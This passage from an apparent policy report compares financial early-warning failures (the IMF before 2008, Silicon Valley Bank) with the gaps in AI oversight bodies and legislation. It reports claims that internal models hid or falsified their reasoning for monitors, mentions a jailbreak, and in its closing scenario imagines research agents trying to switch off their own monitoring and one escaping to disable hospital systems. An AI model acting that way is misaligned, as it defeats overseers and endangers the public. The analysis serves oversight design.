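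In 2006 a team of IMF financial experts described how falling house prices could hurt banks in several countries through their investments in US mortgages, but nobody followed this up. The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* mentioned many of the same risks, but it didn't estimate their size and presented them under reassuring headlines. National officials complained of a "laundry list of warnings, with no prioritization". Even inside the IMF, almost half of the surveyed staff in the departments that dealt with individual countries seldom or never used the report.

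These examples make the warnings look easier to recognise than they were, because the evaluators searched for predictions that came true. An official in 2005 would also have heard many that did not. Still, the IMF could have checked Rajan's argument without first believing it, by trying to find out how much mortgage risk the large banks had actually passed on to others.

### Why little followed

The evaluators put much of the blame on groupthink. Most of the staff were macroeconomists who believed that markets would correct themselves and that rich countries with sophisticated financial systems were unlikely to have major crises. They also deferred to the American and British authorities, who had large teams of economists and confidential data on banks. The IMF's departments shared little information, and they usually commented on one another's reports too late to change them.

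Individual incentives made this worse. Several senior staff members said that strong dissent could "ruin one's career", while conventional assessments that turned out to be wrong carried no penalty. Missing the crisis did far more harm to the world economy than a false alarm would have, but a false alarm was the greater risk to an IMF economist's career. Economists therefore had good reason to set their threshold for speaking up much too high.

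Direct political pressure seems to have mattered less than self-censorship. IMF staff reported no open pressure over their messages on the United States, although the US government repeatedly refused a full IMF assessment of its financial system. Some other large countries did push to soften criticism. One employee explained the reluctance to criticise the largest member countries by saying "you're owned by these governments". But staff spoke more frankly about the Swiss financial system, and the Swiss authorities appreciated it.

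Lack of data was not the main problem. In April 2008 the IMF estimated that financial losses could reach $1 trillion, using only data it could have used earlier. Proposals for monitoring AI often concentrate on getting information from companies. Regulators will need that information, but the IMF's experience suggests that it will be of little use if they have already ruled out the risks it points to.

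The IMF (2011) broadly endorsed the evaluation, and its managing director, Dominique Strauss-Kahn, repeated an earlier admission that the IMF's warnings had not been "sufficiently early, pointed, and effective". But the evaluators noted that the IMF had promised similar reforms after earlier crises and had not carried them all out. A 1995 review after Mexico's crisis had already found that the IMF's culture discouraged frank discussion of risk. Reviews in 1999, 2001 and 2005 had recommended that it connect its work on financial markets with its work on individual countries.

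### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and their investors. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as they deposited money, most of it above the limit for government deposit insurance. The bank put much of this money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value and customers began to withdraw their deposits. On 9 March 2023 they withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the next day. Regulators closed the bank on the morning of 10 March.

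Unlike the IMF, the bank's supervisors had legal powers over it and had inspected it for years. According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its own review, they had 31 unresolved findings against the bank when it failed, about three times the number at similar banks. The main steps were:

| Date | What supervisors knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–22 | The bank was breaching its own limits on long-term interest rate risk | Gave only written advice and spoken comments |
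| 2 November 2021 | It had basic weaknesses in planning for withdrawals | Issued six findings, but kept its liquidity rating satisfactory |
| 31 May 2022 | Its board, risk management and internal audit were ineffective | Issued three findings that required immediate attention |
| 17 August 2022 | Its governance was below standard | Downgraded it for the first time since at least 2017 |
| 15 November 2022 | Its forecasts of interest rate risk were unreliable | Issued one finding and planned another downgrade |
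| 1 December 2022 | Withdrawals were its greatest exposure in a recession | Sent a memo to senior officials |
| 10 March 2023 | The bank failed | Had not finished the second downgrade or an enforcement agreement |

All six findings from November 2021 were still open when the bank failed 16 months later. Supervisors had considered lowering the governance rating in autumn 2021 but decided they didn't have enough support, partly because a previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months before. They then spent about nine months collecting more evidence.

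After the downgrade, supervisors began drafting a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement that would have required the bank to fix its problems. The draft passed between several offices and waited for the results of further examinations, and the bank failed before supervisors delivered it. The Federal Reserve's summary puts this stage at more than seven months, which is right if the count starts on 21 July 2022, when supervisors presented the ratings to the bank's board. A more detailed Federal Reserve chapter places the start of drafting after the formal letter of 17 August, a little under seven months before the failure.

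The bank's own stress test had also given a warning. From July 2022 the bank had to hold enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* reports that the test showed a shortfall of about $18 billion at the end of August. Supervisors and managers both called this shortfall "operational", meaning that the bank had assets but had not arranged to turn them into cash quickly enough. In October the bank changed the test's assumptions, which lowered the amount it needed by about $13 billion. It had also responded to a breach of its interest rate limits earlier that year by assuming that customers would leave their deposits for longer. Supervisors knew about the October changes but planned to assess them in 2023.

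Staff gave several reasons for the delays. They said that since 2018 they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticising them, although no formal policy required this. In 2021 they had dropped a planned agreement about the bank's computer systems because they thought policymakers would not support it. The bank was also very profitable, which made its weaknesses look less urgent. Requiring more evidence protects banks from mistaken criticism, but it works like a stricter alarm threshold, and here it used up most of the lead time.

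The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, also found that supervision had "lacked urgency", according to JD Supra. This outside review is useful because an organisation reviewing its own failures could be too lenient. The office thought that more decisive action could have helped the bank reduce its weaknesses, though nobody can be sure that this would have saved it. Once the run started, there was almost no time to respond. Silicon Valley Bank lost twice as much in one day as the $19 billion in deposits that Washington Mutual, a much larger bank that failed in 2008, lost over 16 days.

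### The watchdogs created after 2008

The bodies that governments created after the global crisis mostly monitor the whole financial system, so none of them was responsible for supervising Silicon Valley Bank. Their powers to act on the dangers they identify differ greatly.

| Body | Main sources of data | Who decides | Power | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Warning Exercise | National data, market participants and academics | IMF and Financial Stability Board | Advice | Confidential |
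| European Systemic Risk Board | Mostly summaries from supervisors | Mainly the heads of central banks | Warnings, and recommendations that need a reply | Decided case by case |
| US Financial Stability Oversight Council | US regulators and a research office in the Treasury | Mainly the heads of regulators, with the Treasury secretary in the chair | Recommendations; can place a non-bank firm under Federal Reserve supervision | Annual report |
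| Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee | The Bank and other UK regulators | Bank officials, the head of the Financial Conduct Authority and outside members | Binding directions on certain tools; recommendations | Meeting records and a report twice a year |

The Early Warning Exercise has the least power. It focuses on tail risks, or unlikely but very damaging events, and the IMF presents the results to a committee of ministers and central bank governors. The IMF wants each warning to describe a plausible scenario, the consequences of doing nothing and the policies that would help. This corrects the old habit of listing risks without setting priorities. But the results are secret, so outsiders cannot tell how often the warnings have been right or whether anyone acted on them.

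The European Systemic Risk Board cannot force anyone to act, but a government or supervisor that receives one of its recommendations must say what it has done or justify doing nothing, a duty known as "act or explain". A warning carries no such duty. In November 2016 the Board published warnings to eight countries about their housing markets. By 2019 it judged that six of them (Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden) had not done enough, and it sent them recommendations. Some of the six had taken measures since the warnings, which may have had some effect, but three years passed before the Board required a reply. The Board's independence is also weakened because the central bank governors who vote on warnings often come from the countries concerned.

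The Financial Policy Committee can give the two main British financial regulators binding orders, for example to limit how much people may borrow against their homes. It has often relied on recommendations instead. In June 2014 it recommended limiting mortgages of at least 4.5 times the borrower's income to 15% of a lender's new mortgages. The regulators put the limit into effect within four months.

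The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has a worse record in areas where it has less authority. In 2018 the Committee drew attention to risks from borrowing by funds that invest for pension schemes. When British government bonds fell sharply in September 2022, many of these funds had to sell bonds to raise cash, which pushed prices down further. The Bank bought about £19 billion of bonds to stop the spiral. The Committee did not recommend a minimum level of resilience for the funds until March 2023, after the crisis. The pensions regulator, which the Committee cannot direct, issued guidance in response the next month.

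### A power that the US council rarely uses

The Financial Stability Oversight Council can "designate" a large firm that is not a bank, such as an insurer, if the firm's failure or activities could threaten US financial stability. The Federal Reserve then supervises the firm under stricter rules. Two thirds of the Council's voting members, including the Treasury secretary, must vote for designation. The Council has not designated a firm for more than a decade, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*, and the last designated firms lost that status during the first Trump administration.

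In March 2026 the Council proposed new guidance, published in the Federal Register (2026), that would make designation harder. The Council would first try to deal with a risky activity across the whole industry, and turn to a single firm only if that failed. It would also have to find that the benefits of designation justified the costs, taking into account how likely the firm was to get into trouble. A threat would count only if it could do "severe damage" to the wider economy, whereas the 2023 version required a substantial impairment of the financial system's ability to support the economy. Asset managers and insurers welcomed the proposal, which would make Federal Reserve supervision of such firms "all but impossible", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Shift on Nonbank Risks Hailed by Asset Managers, Insurers* (2026).

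Weighing the chance of failure against the cost of acting is sensible in principle and resembles the rule for setting an alarm threshold, but the chance is hard to estimate for a single firm. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors knew the bank far better than the Council knows most insurers, yet in August 2022 they judged its safety did not appear to be threatened. If officials tend to underestimate such risks, requiring them to estimate the probability of failure will usually favour doing nothing.

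Another part of the proposal could make warnings harder to ignore. In some cases the Council would notify a regulator of a risk in writing and ask it to say by a set date what action it proposed to take. This is close to the European rule and might achieve more than an unused designation power.

### Should warnings be public?

The usual case for private warnings is that people speak more frankly in private and that a public warning might start the panic it describes. In their response to the 2011 evaluation, IMF staff hoped for frank discussion of vulnerabilities "at least in private" (IMF, 2011). Yet before the crisis, staff had given the IMF's board largely the same optimistic message in confidential sessions as in public reports. Privacy does not make staff candid if they fear their own managers or do not see the danger. IMF teams did pass some sensitive messages to governments orally,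 but some of the officials later admitted that they could not remember them. The only written record, a concluding statement, left those messages out.

Public warnings create more pressure, but they are easy to dismiss. Rajan's speech was public from the start. When the IMF published its $1 trillion estimate in 2008, senior officials in some advanced economies called it alarmist. By that summer, the IMF's public statements had become more reassuring again.

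The case for keeping a warning private is stronger when it concerns a single bank. If supervisors had published Silicon Valley Bank's downgrade in August 2022, its uninsured depositors might have fled seven months earlier. But supervisors could still have acted quickly in private by giving the bank a confidential order with a deadline, and the Federal Reserve's review suggests they could have limited the risks it took while it fixed its problems. A risk that builds across a whole housing market is better suited to a public warning, because no single institution faces a run and voters may need to understand why borrowing is becoming harder.

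In both settings, the most useful safeguard is probably a written warning to a named person or agency that has to reply by a fixed date. The warning can stay confidential while publishing it would be dangerous, and be released later. The IMF already releases some internal documents after five years. If it did the same with each Early Warning Exercise, outsiders could count its false alarms and missed crises, and see which governments had acted.

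## Which institutions could watch AI indicators and act on them

A warning that requires a response needs someone with the evidence to issue it and someone with a duty to answer it. A bank has one supervisor that does most of this work. Responsibility for AI is spread across more institutions, so it helps to divide the work into five jobs: collecting data, checking their accuracy, interpreting them, warning those who can respond, and compelling a company to act if it won't do so voluntarily.

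### What existing bodies may do

The European Union has the widest legal powers. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, and the Commission can enforce those rules from 2 August 2026. Articles 91 to 93 let the Commission demand documents from a developer, test the model itself, and ask the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

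A scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office. Under Article 90, the panel can issue a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for the systemic risk rules. The alert must give facts and reasons. An alert allows the Commission to investigate but doesn't require it to, so alerts are weaker than the European Systemic Risk Board's "act or explain" recommendations. The panel has no direct right to a company's records and must ask the Commission to request them.

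The main US body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has much less authority. It is part of the Commerce Department and tests models that developers agree to share. Mehta notes that the government redirected it towards standards and innovation in 2025, and that it concentrates on demonstrable cyber, biological and chemical risks. Loss of control is therefore a marginal part of its work. A 2023 executive order had required developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety tests to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

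State laws fill some of the gap. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The largest developers must also send the office summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is small for a company with billions in revenue. SB 53 gives no official the power to halt a model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator.

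Britain's AI Security Institute probably has more technical experience than most of these bodies, and its tests exposed some of the behaviour described earlier. But it is part of a government department, not a regulator. It works by agreement with developers and cannot order them to hand over a model or delay a release.

| Body | Collect | Check | Interpret | Warn | Compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
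| EU AI Office | Can demand documents | Can test models | Yes | Yes | Can seek restrictions or recall, backed by fines |
| EU scientific panel | Only through the Commission | Advises on tests | Yes | Qualified alerts | No |
| CAISI (US) | By agreement | By agreement | Mainly cyber, biological and chemical risks | Yes | No |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | By agreement | By agreement | Yes | Yes | No |
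| California's Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports and summaries of internal risk | No right to test models | Little | Yearly anonymised report | No; the attorney general can seek penalties |
| International AI Safety Report | Published research | No | Yes | In general terms | No |
| METR | By invitation | By invitation | Yes | Yes, subject to redactions | No |

The International AI Safety Report is a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It can show governments that a type of risk is growing, but not that one company's indicator readings rose last week. METR could identify such a rise at Anthropic because the company invited it in, but Anthropic still decided what the public could read.

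The biggest gap is in combining readings from different companies quickly enough to act on them. California may receive reports from several developers, but SB 53 doesn't require anyone to compare them within days. No US or British body can require a company to let it test a model to check the company's figures. Even a body that can compel companies to act may have no duty to respond to a warning. The Commission can act on a qualified alert or ignore it. A company that receives a warning from CAISI or the AI Security Institute doesn't have to reply either.

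### Models that outsiders may never see

These gaps matter more if companies stop releasing their most capable models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released, and that these models have been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some employees think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

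The sources are anonymous, and "many" could mean a few dozen people or most of the research staff. Worried employees are also more likely to talk to a reporter. But the account fits what both companies have disclosed about their models' behaviour, and the sources have seen systems that outsiders have not. The account justifies asking for the test results, though it can't replace them.

One option under discussion is to keep future models for internal use only. That would protect the public from some kinds of misuse, but it would also remove the public release that triggers most outside scrutiny, while the company kept running the model on its own computers and perhaps let it do research. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility starts in training. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that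 could slow its releases.

How far the EU's rules apply to such models is uncertain. Mehta concludes that the AI Act covers some development before a model goes on the market, but that tools a company never means to sell fall largely outside it. Recital 97 in the Act's preamble gives some basis for arguing otherwise. It exempts models used for purely internal processes under certain conditions, but states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. A developer would probably reply that the Act's articles apply to models placed on the market, and that a preamble cannot create a duty that the articles lack.

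California's summaries of internal risk are therefore unusually valuable, but the companies write them. SB 53 gives regulators a second source of information by protecting employees who report a serious danger to the attorney general or federal authorities, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. A researcher on another team who noticed something alarming might not qualify. IMF economists kept quiet about the financial system partly to protect their careers, so a narrow definition could deprive regulators of some of their best information.

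### Blocking a model without a law for it

The US government has already forced a company to withdraw two AI models by using export controls, which were designed for other purposes. On 12 June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied both inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic is complying with a government order*). Anthropic responded by shutting both models down for everyone. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*).

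The order was fast, but its basis was hard to examine. *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the government gave Anthropic no specific details of its national security concern. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that an official later blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities. Anthropic said the rationale was wrong. Techdirt reports that a jailbreak triggered the order and that the tip came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors. If so, the government learned of the problem from a business partner, with no monitoring body involved.

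Egan (2026), in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, describes the controls as "unprecedented". They are also an awkward tool for this purpose. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, notes that export controls have worked far worse for software and data than for physical goods. Because the controls govern who has access, they also do nothing directly about a model that misbehaves while American staff are using it.

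### The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 a leaked bill started an argument about what should replace such improvised orders. Anthropic had been circulating the draft in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes the conditions for blocking a model:

- The risk must be foreseeable and imminent.
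- It must involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people.
- It must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
- The Commerce Department must persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official may suspend the model.

Independent evaluators would check the companies' models and report any imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. A company could pay its own evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

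Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Hashim (2026) objects in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft would let evaluators certify themselves and would never allow the Commerce Department to set standards for them. The court would decide whether to block a model "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

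Anthropic's draft would also override frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. The FRONTIER Act would do much the same, but the draft would go further and prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. However, Hashim considers the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act's.

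*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defending the approach. Cimino argued that the power to halt a model is substantial, that the law should guard against its abuse, and that courts should apply a meaningful standard. The damage thresholds came from California law. He accepted that the bar must not be so high that nobody uses the power when it is needed, and said that Anthropic would revise the wording on state laws. He also said that the bill would not replace export controls. That fits poorly with a ban on suspension by any other agency, so the revised text would need to explain how the ban and export controls work together.

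Cimino compared the procedure to the way courts handle urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz replied that this comparison fails because mistakes with frontier AI could be irreversible. He wants the government to be able to block a model first and defend the decision in court afterwards. He thinks that the June order already worked this way but that its improvised form damaged relations with allies, so a formal power with a quick appeal would be better.

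Anthropic's concern about abuse is reasonable after June, and a company would have little protection if officials never had to show their evidence. The word "imminent" is a more serious problem for early warning. In Greenwood and colleagues' business red zone, a banking crisis was usually more than a year away, if it came at all. Few courts would call that imminent, though the risk was high enough to justify action. The draft might not require an evaluator to report an equivalent sign at an AI company.

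The instruction to consider only the harm of blocking also leaves out the harm that blocking would prevent. The court would know that the danger exceeded the threshold, but it would have no instruction to treat a risk to millions of people differently from a risk to 51.

A time limit could reconcile some of these aims. Without hearing the other side, federal judges can already issue a temporary restraining order, which normally expires within 14 days. A law could allow a pause of that length on modest evidence from an independent evaluator. To extend it, the government would have to show its reasons and meet a much higher standard of evidence. The developer would lose two weeks to a false alarm, slightly less than Anthropic lost in June.

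On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was still urging Congress to act, in a letter proposing five kinds of safety regulation. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that his proposals have been poorly received outside the company.

### Five ways to organise the work

A single national coordinator, as in Mehta's reporting system, would be the simplest way to combine the readings. One office could notice that two companies had the same problem, and everyone would know whom to call. But it would need staff who understand frontier models, and companies can pay such people far more. Whichever government controls the office might also use it for its own ends. The June order shows how this could happen, since officials could use a vague warning to punish a company they disliked.

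Much of that danger comes from combining the power to warn with the power to block. A coordinator that could demand readings and publish warnings, but had to ask a court to block a model, would have fewer ways to threaten a company. It could still leak secrets or spread unjustified alarm, so it would need confidentiality rules and a record of its false alarms.

Some governments may prefer a council of existing regulators. Health, banking and aviation authorities already have legal powers over the organisations that use AI, and they know what happens when a hospital or an airline loses a system. A council would work well for risks that come from many organisations depending on the same AI system, but less well for a research agent that runs only on its developer's computers, because no member would be responsible for it. Councils can also be slow to use their powers, as the US Financial Stability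 Oversight Council has been.

AI companies and their customers operate across borders, so there is a case for an international board like the Financial Stability Board (FSB). The FSB's members include the United States and China, where companies train most of the leading models. A similar board for AI could agree on definitions and let governments compare indicator readings without sending all their data to one country. But the FSB's decisions are not binding under its charter, and it depends on national authorities for information. Its survey of how these authorities monitor AI in finance found that most reporting by firms is voluntary, and that only just over half of the supervisors who collect data publish any results. An international board could help governments choose indicators over several years, but it would be little use in an emergency that lasts a weekend.

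Licensed private evaluators could supply the missing expertise. Mehta describes a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark in which governments would set the outcomes they want and license private regulators that compete to oversee AI developers. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies these regulators would oversee. Competition might encourage better methods, but it might equally encourage leniency. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects evaluators under the Anthropic draft to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding checks.

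An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how evaluators are chosen and paid strongly affects the accuracy of their reports. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) assigned some auditors to factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had a second team repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. AI evaluations are harder to repeat than smoke readings, but an AI regulator could copy all of these arrangements. Under Anthropic's draft, companies would choose and pay their own evaluators, so it lacks the most important of these arrangements.

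Developers will have to do some of the monitoring under any of these designs, because they hold the records and only they can pause an agent within minutes. But they lose money when they pause one, and Mills reports that some employees fear executives will put profits before safety. It would therefore make sense to leave the first response to the developer but require it to tell an outside body what it saw and did.

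These arrangements can be combined. Mehta points out that a public coordinator could gather reports from several licensed evaluators, with an international body agreeing on the format, much as the Basel Committee writes standards that national supervisors apply. Governments could create the coordinator before they settle the hardest choice, which is who may stop a model.

### Two alarms in one week

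Suppose companies A and B, both in California, use unreleased models as research agents and sell older models in Europe and Britain. Each company counts how often its agents try to switch off their own monitoring, and sets an alarm at 10 attempts per 10,000 tasks. A's rate reaches 14 on Monday 7 December 2026 and B's reaches 12 on Thursday 10 December, though safeguards block every attempt.

Each alarm might be a fluke, but the two together are more informative. If each company had one random alarm a year on average, and the alarms were unrelated, both would fall in the same week only about once in 52 years. It is therefore worth looking for a shared cause, which could be serious, such as a training method that both companies recently adopted, or trivial, such as a faulty update to monitoring software that both use. Neither company can tell, because neither knows about the other's alarm.

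Safety staff at company A learn of their alarm on Monday and those at company B learn of theirs on Thursday, but no outside body has a right to know on either day. Under SB 53, a critical incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Blocked attempts may or may not qualify, and the companies make the first judgement. If both decide that they do, A must report to California's Office of Emergency Services by 22 December and B by 25 December. The office might be the first body to know about both alarms, and it might not know until the 25th.

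Four weeks later, the same events would also fall under New York's law. If they met its definition of an incident, its 72-hour deadline would require both reports within six days of the first alarm.

Now suppose that on Saturday 12 December A's agent finds a way out and disables computer systems at hospitals in France and Britain.

| | After the two alarms | After the hospitals lose their systems |
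|---|---|---|
| United States | CAISI learns only if a company tells it. The Commerce Department could restrict foreign nationals' access, as in June, if it knew of the problem. | If lives are in imminent danger, A has 24 hours to tell an authority. The Commerce Department could restrict access, and prosecutors could investigate any crime. |
| European Union | No serious incident has occurred, so companies need not report one. The scientific panel could issue an alert if someone gave it enough evidence. | If the Act covers the model and A follows the EU's code of practice, A reports within two days. The Commission could demand documents, test the model and seek limits on its availability in the EU. |
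| Britain | The AI Security Institute learns only if a company or another government tells it. It can offer help. | The Institute can advise. Ministers could make temporary emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 if existing laws were not enough. |

The Commission and British ministers could protect their own hospitals, for example by having them disconnect from affected services, but neither could switch off A's computers in California. A could do that immediately if it still had control. Nobody would have an obvious duty to warn B, whose agents may have the same fault. A could call B, but its lawyers might worry about sharing secrets or about whether agreeing to pause together would break competition law.

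The first week would change under a small rule requiring each company to send a coordinator a short notice within 24 hours of any alarm. The notice would give the reading, the threshold and the main tools and training methods behind the model. The coordinator would have both notices by Friday 11 December, two weeks before California's deadline for B and a day before the agent got out. It could then ask both companies to restrict their agents over the weekend while engineers compared the two systems. It could make that request without having the power to block a model, and if either company refused, it could go to court on Friday night.
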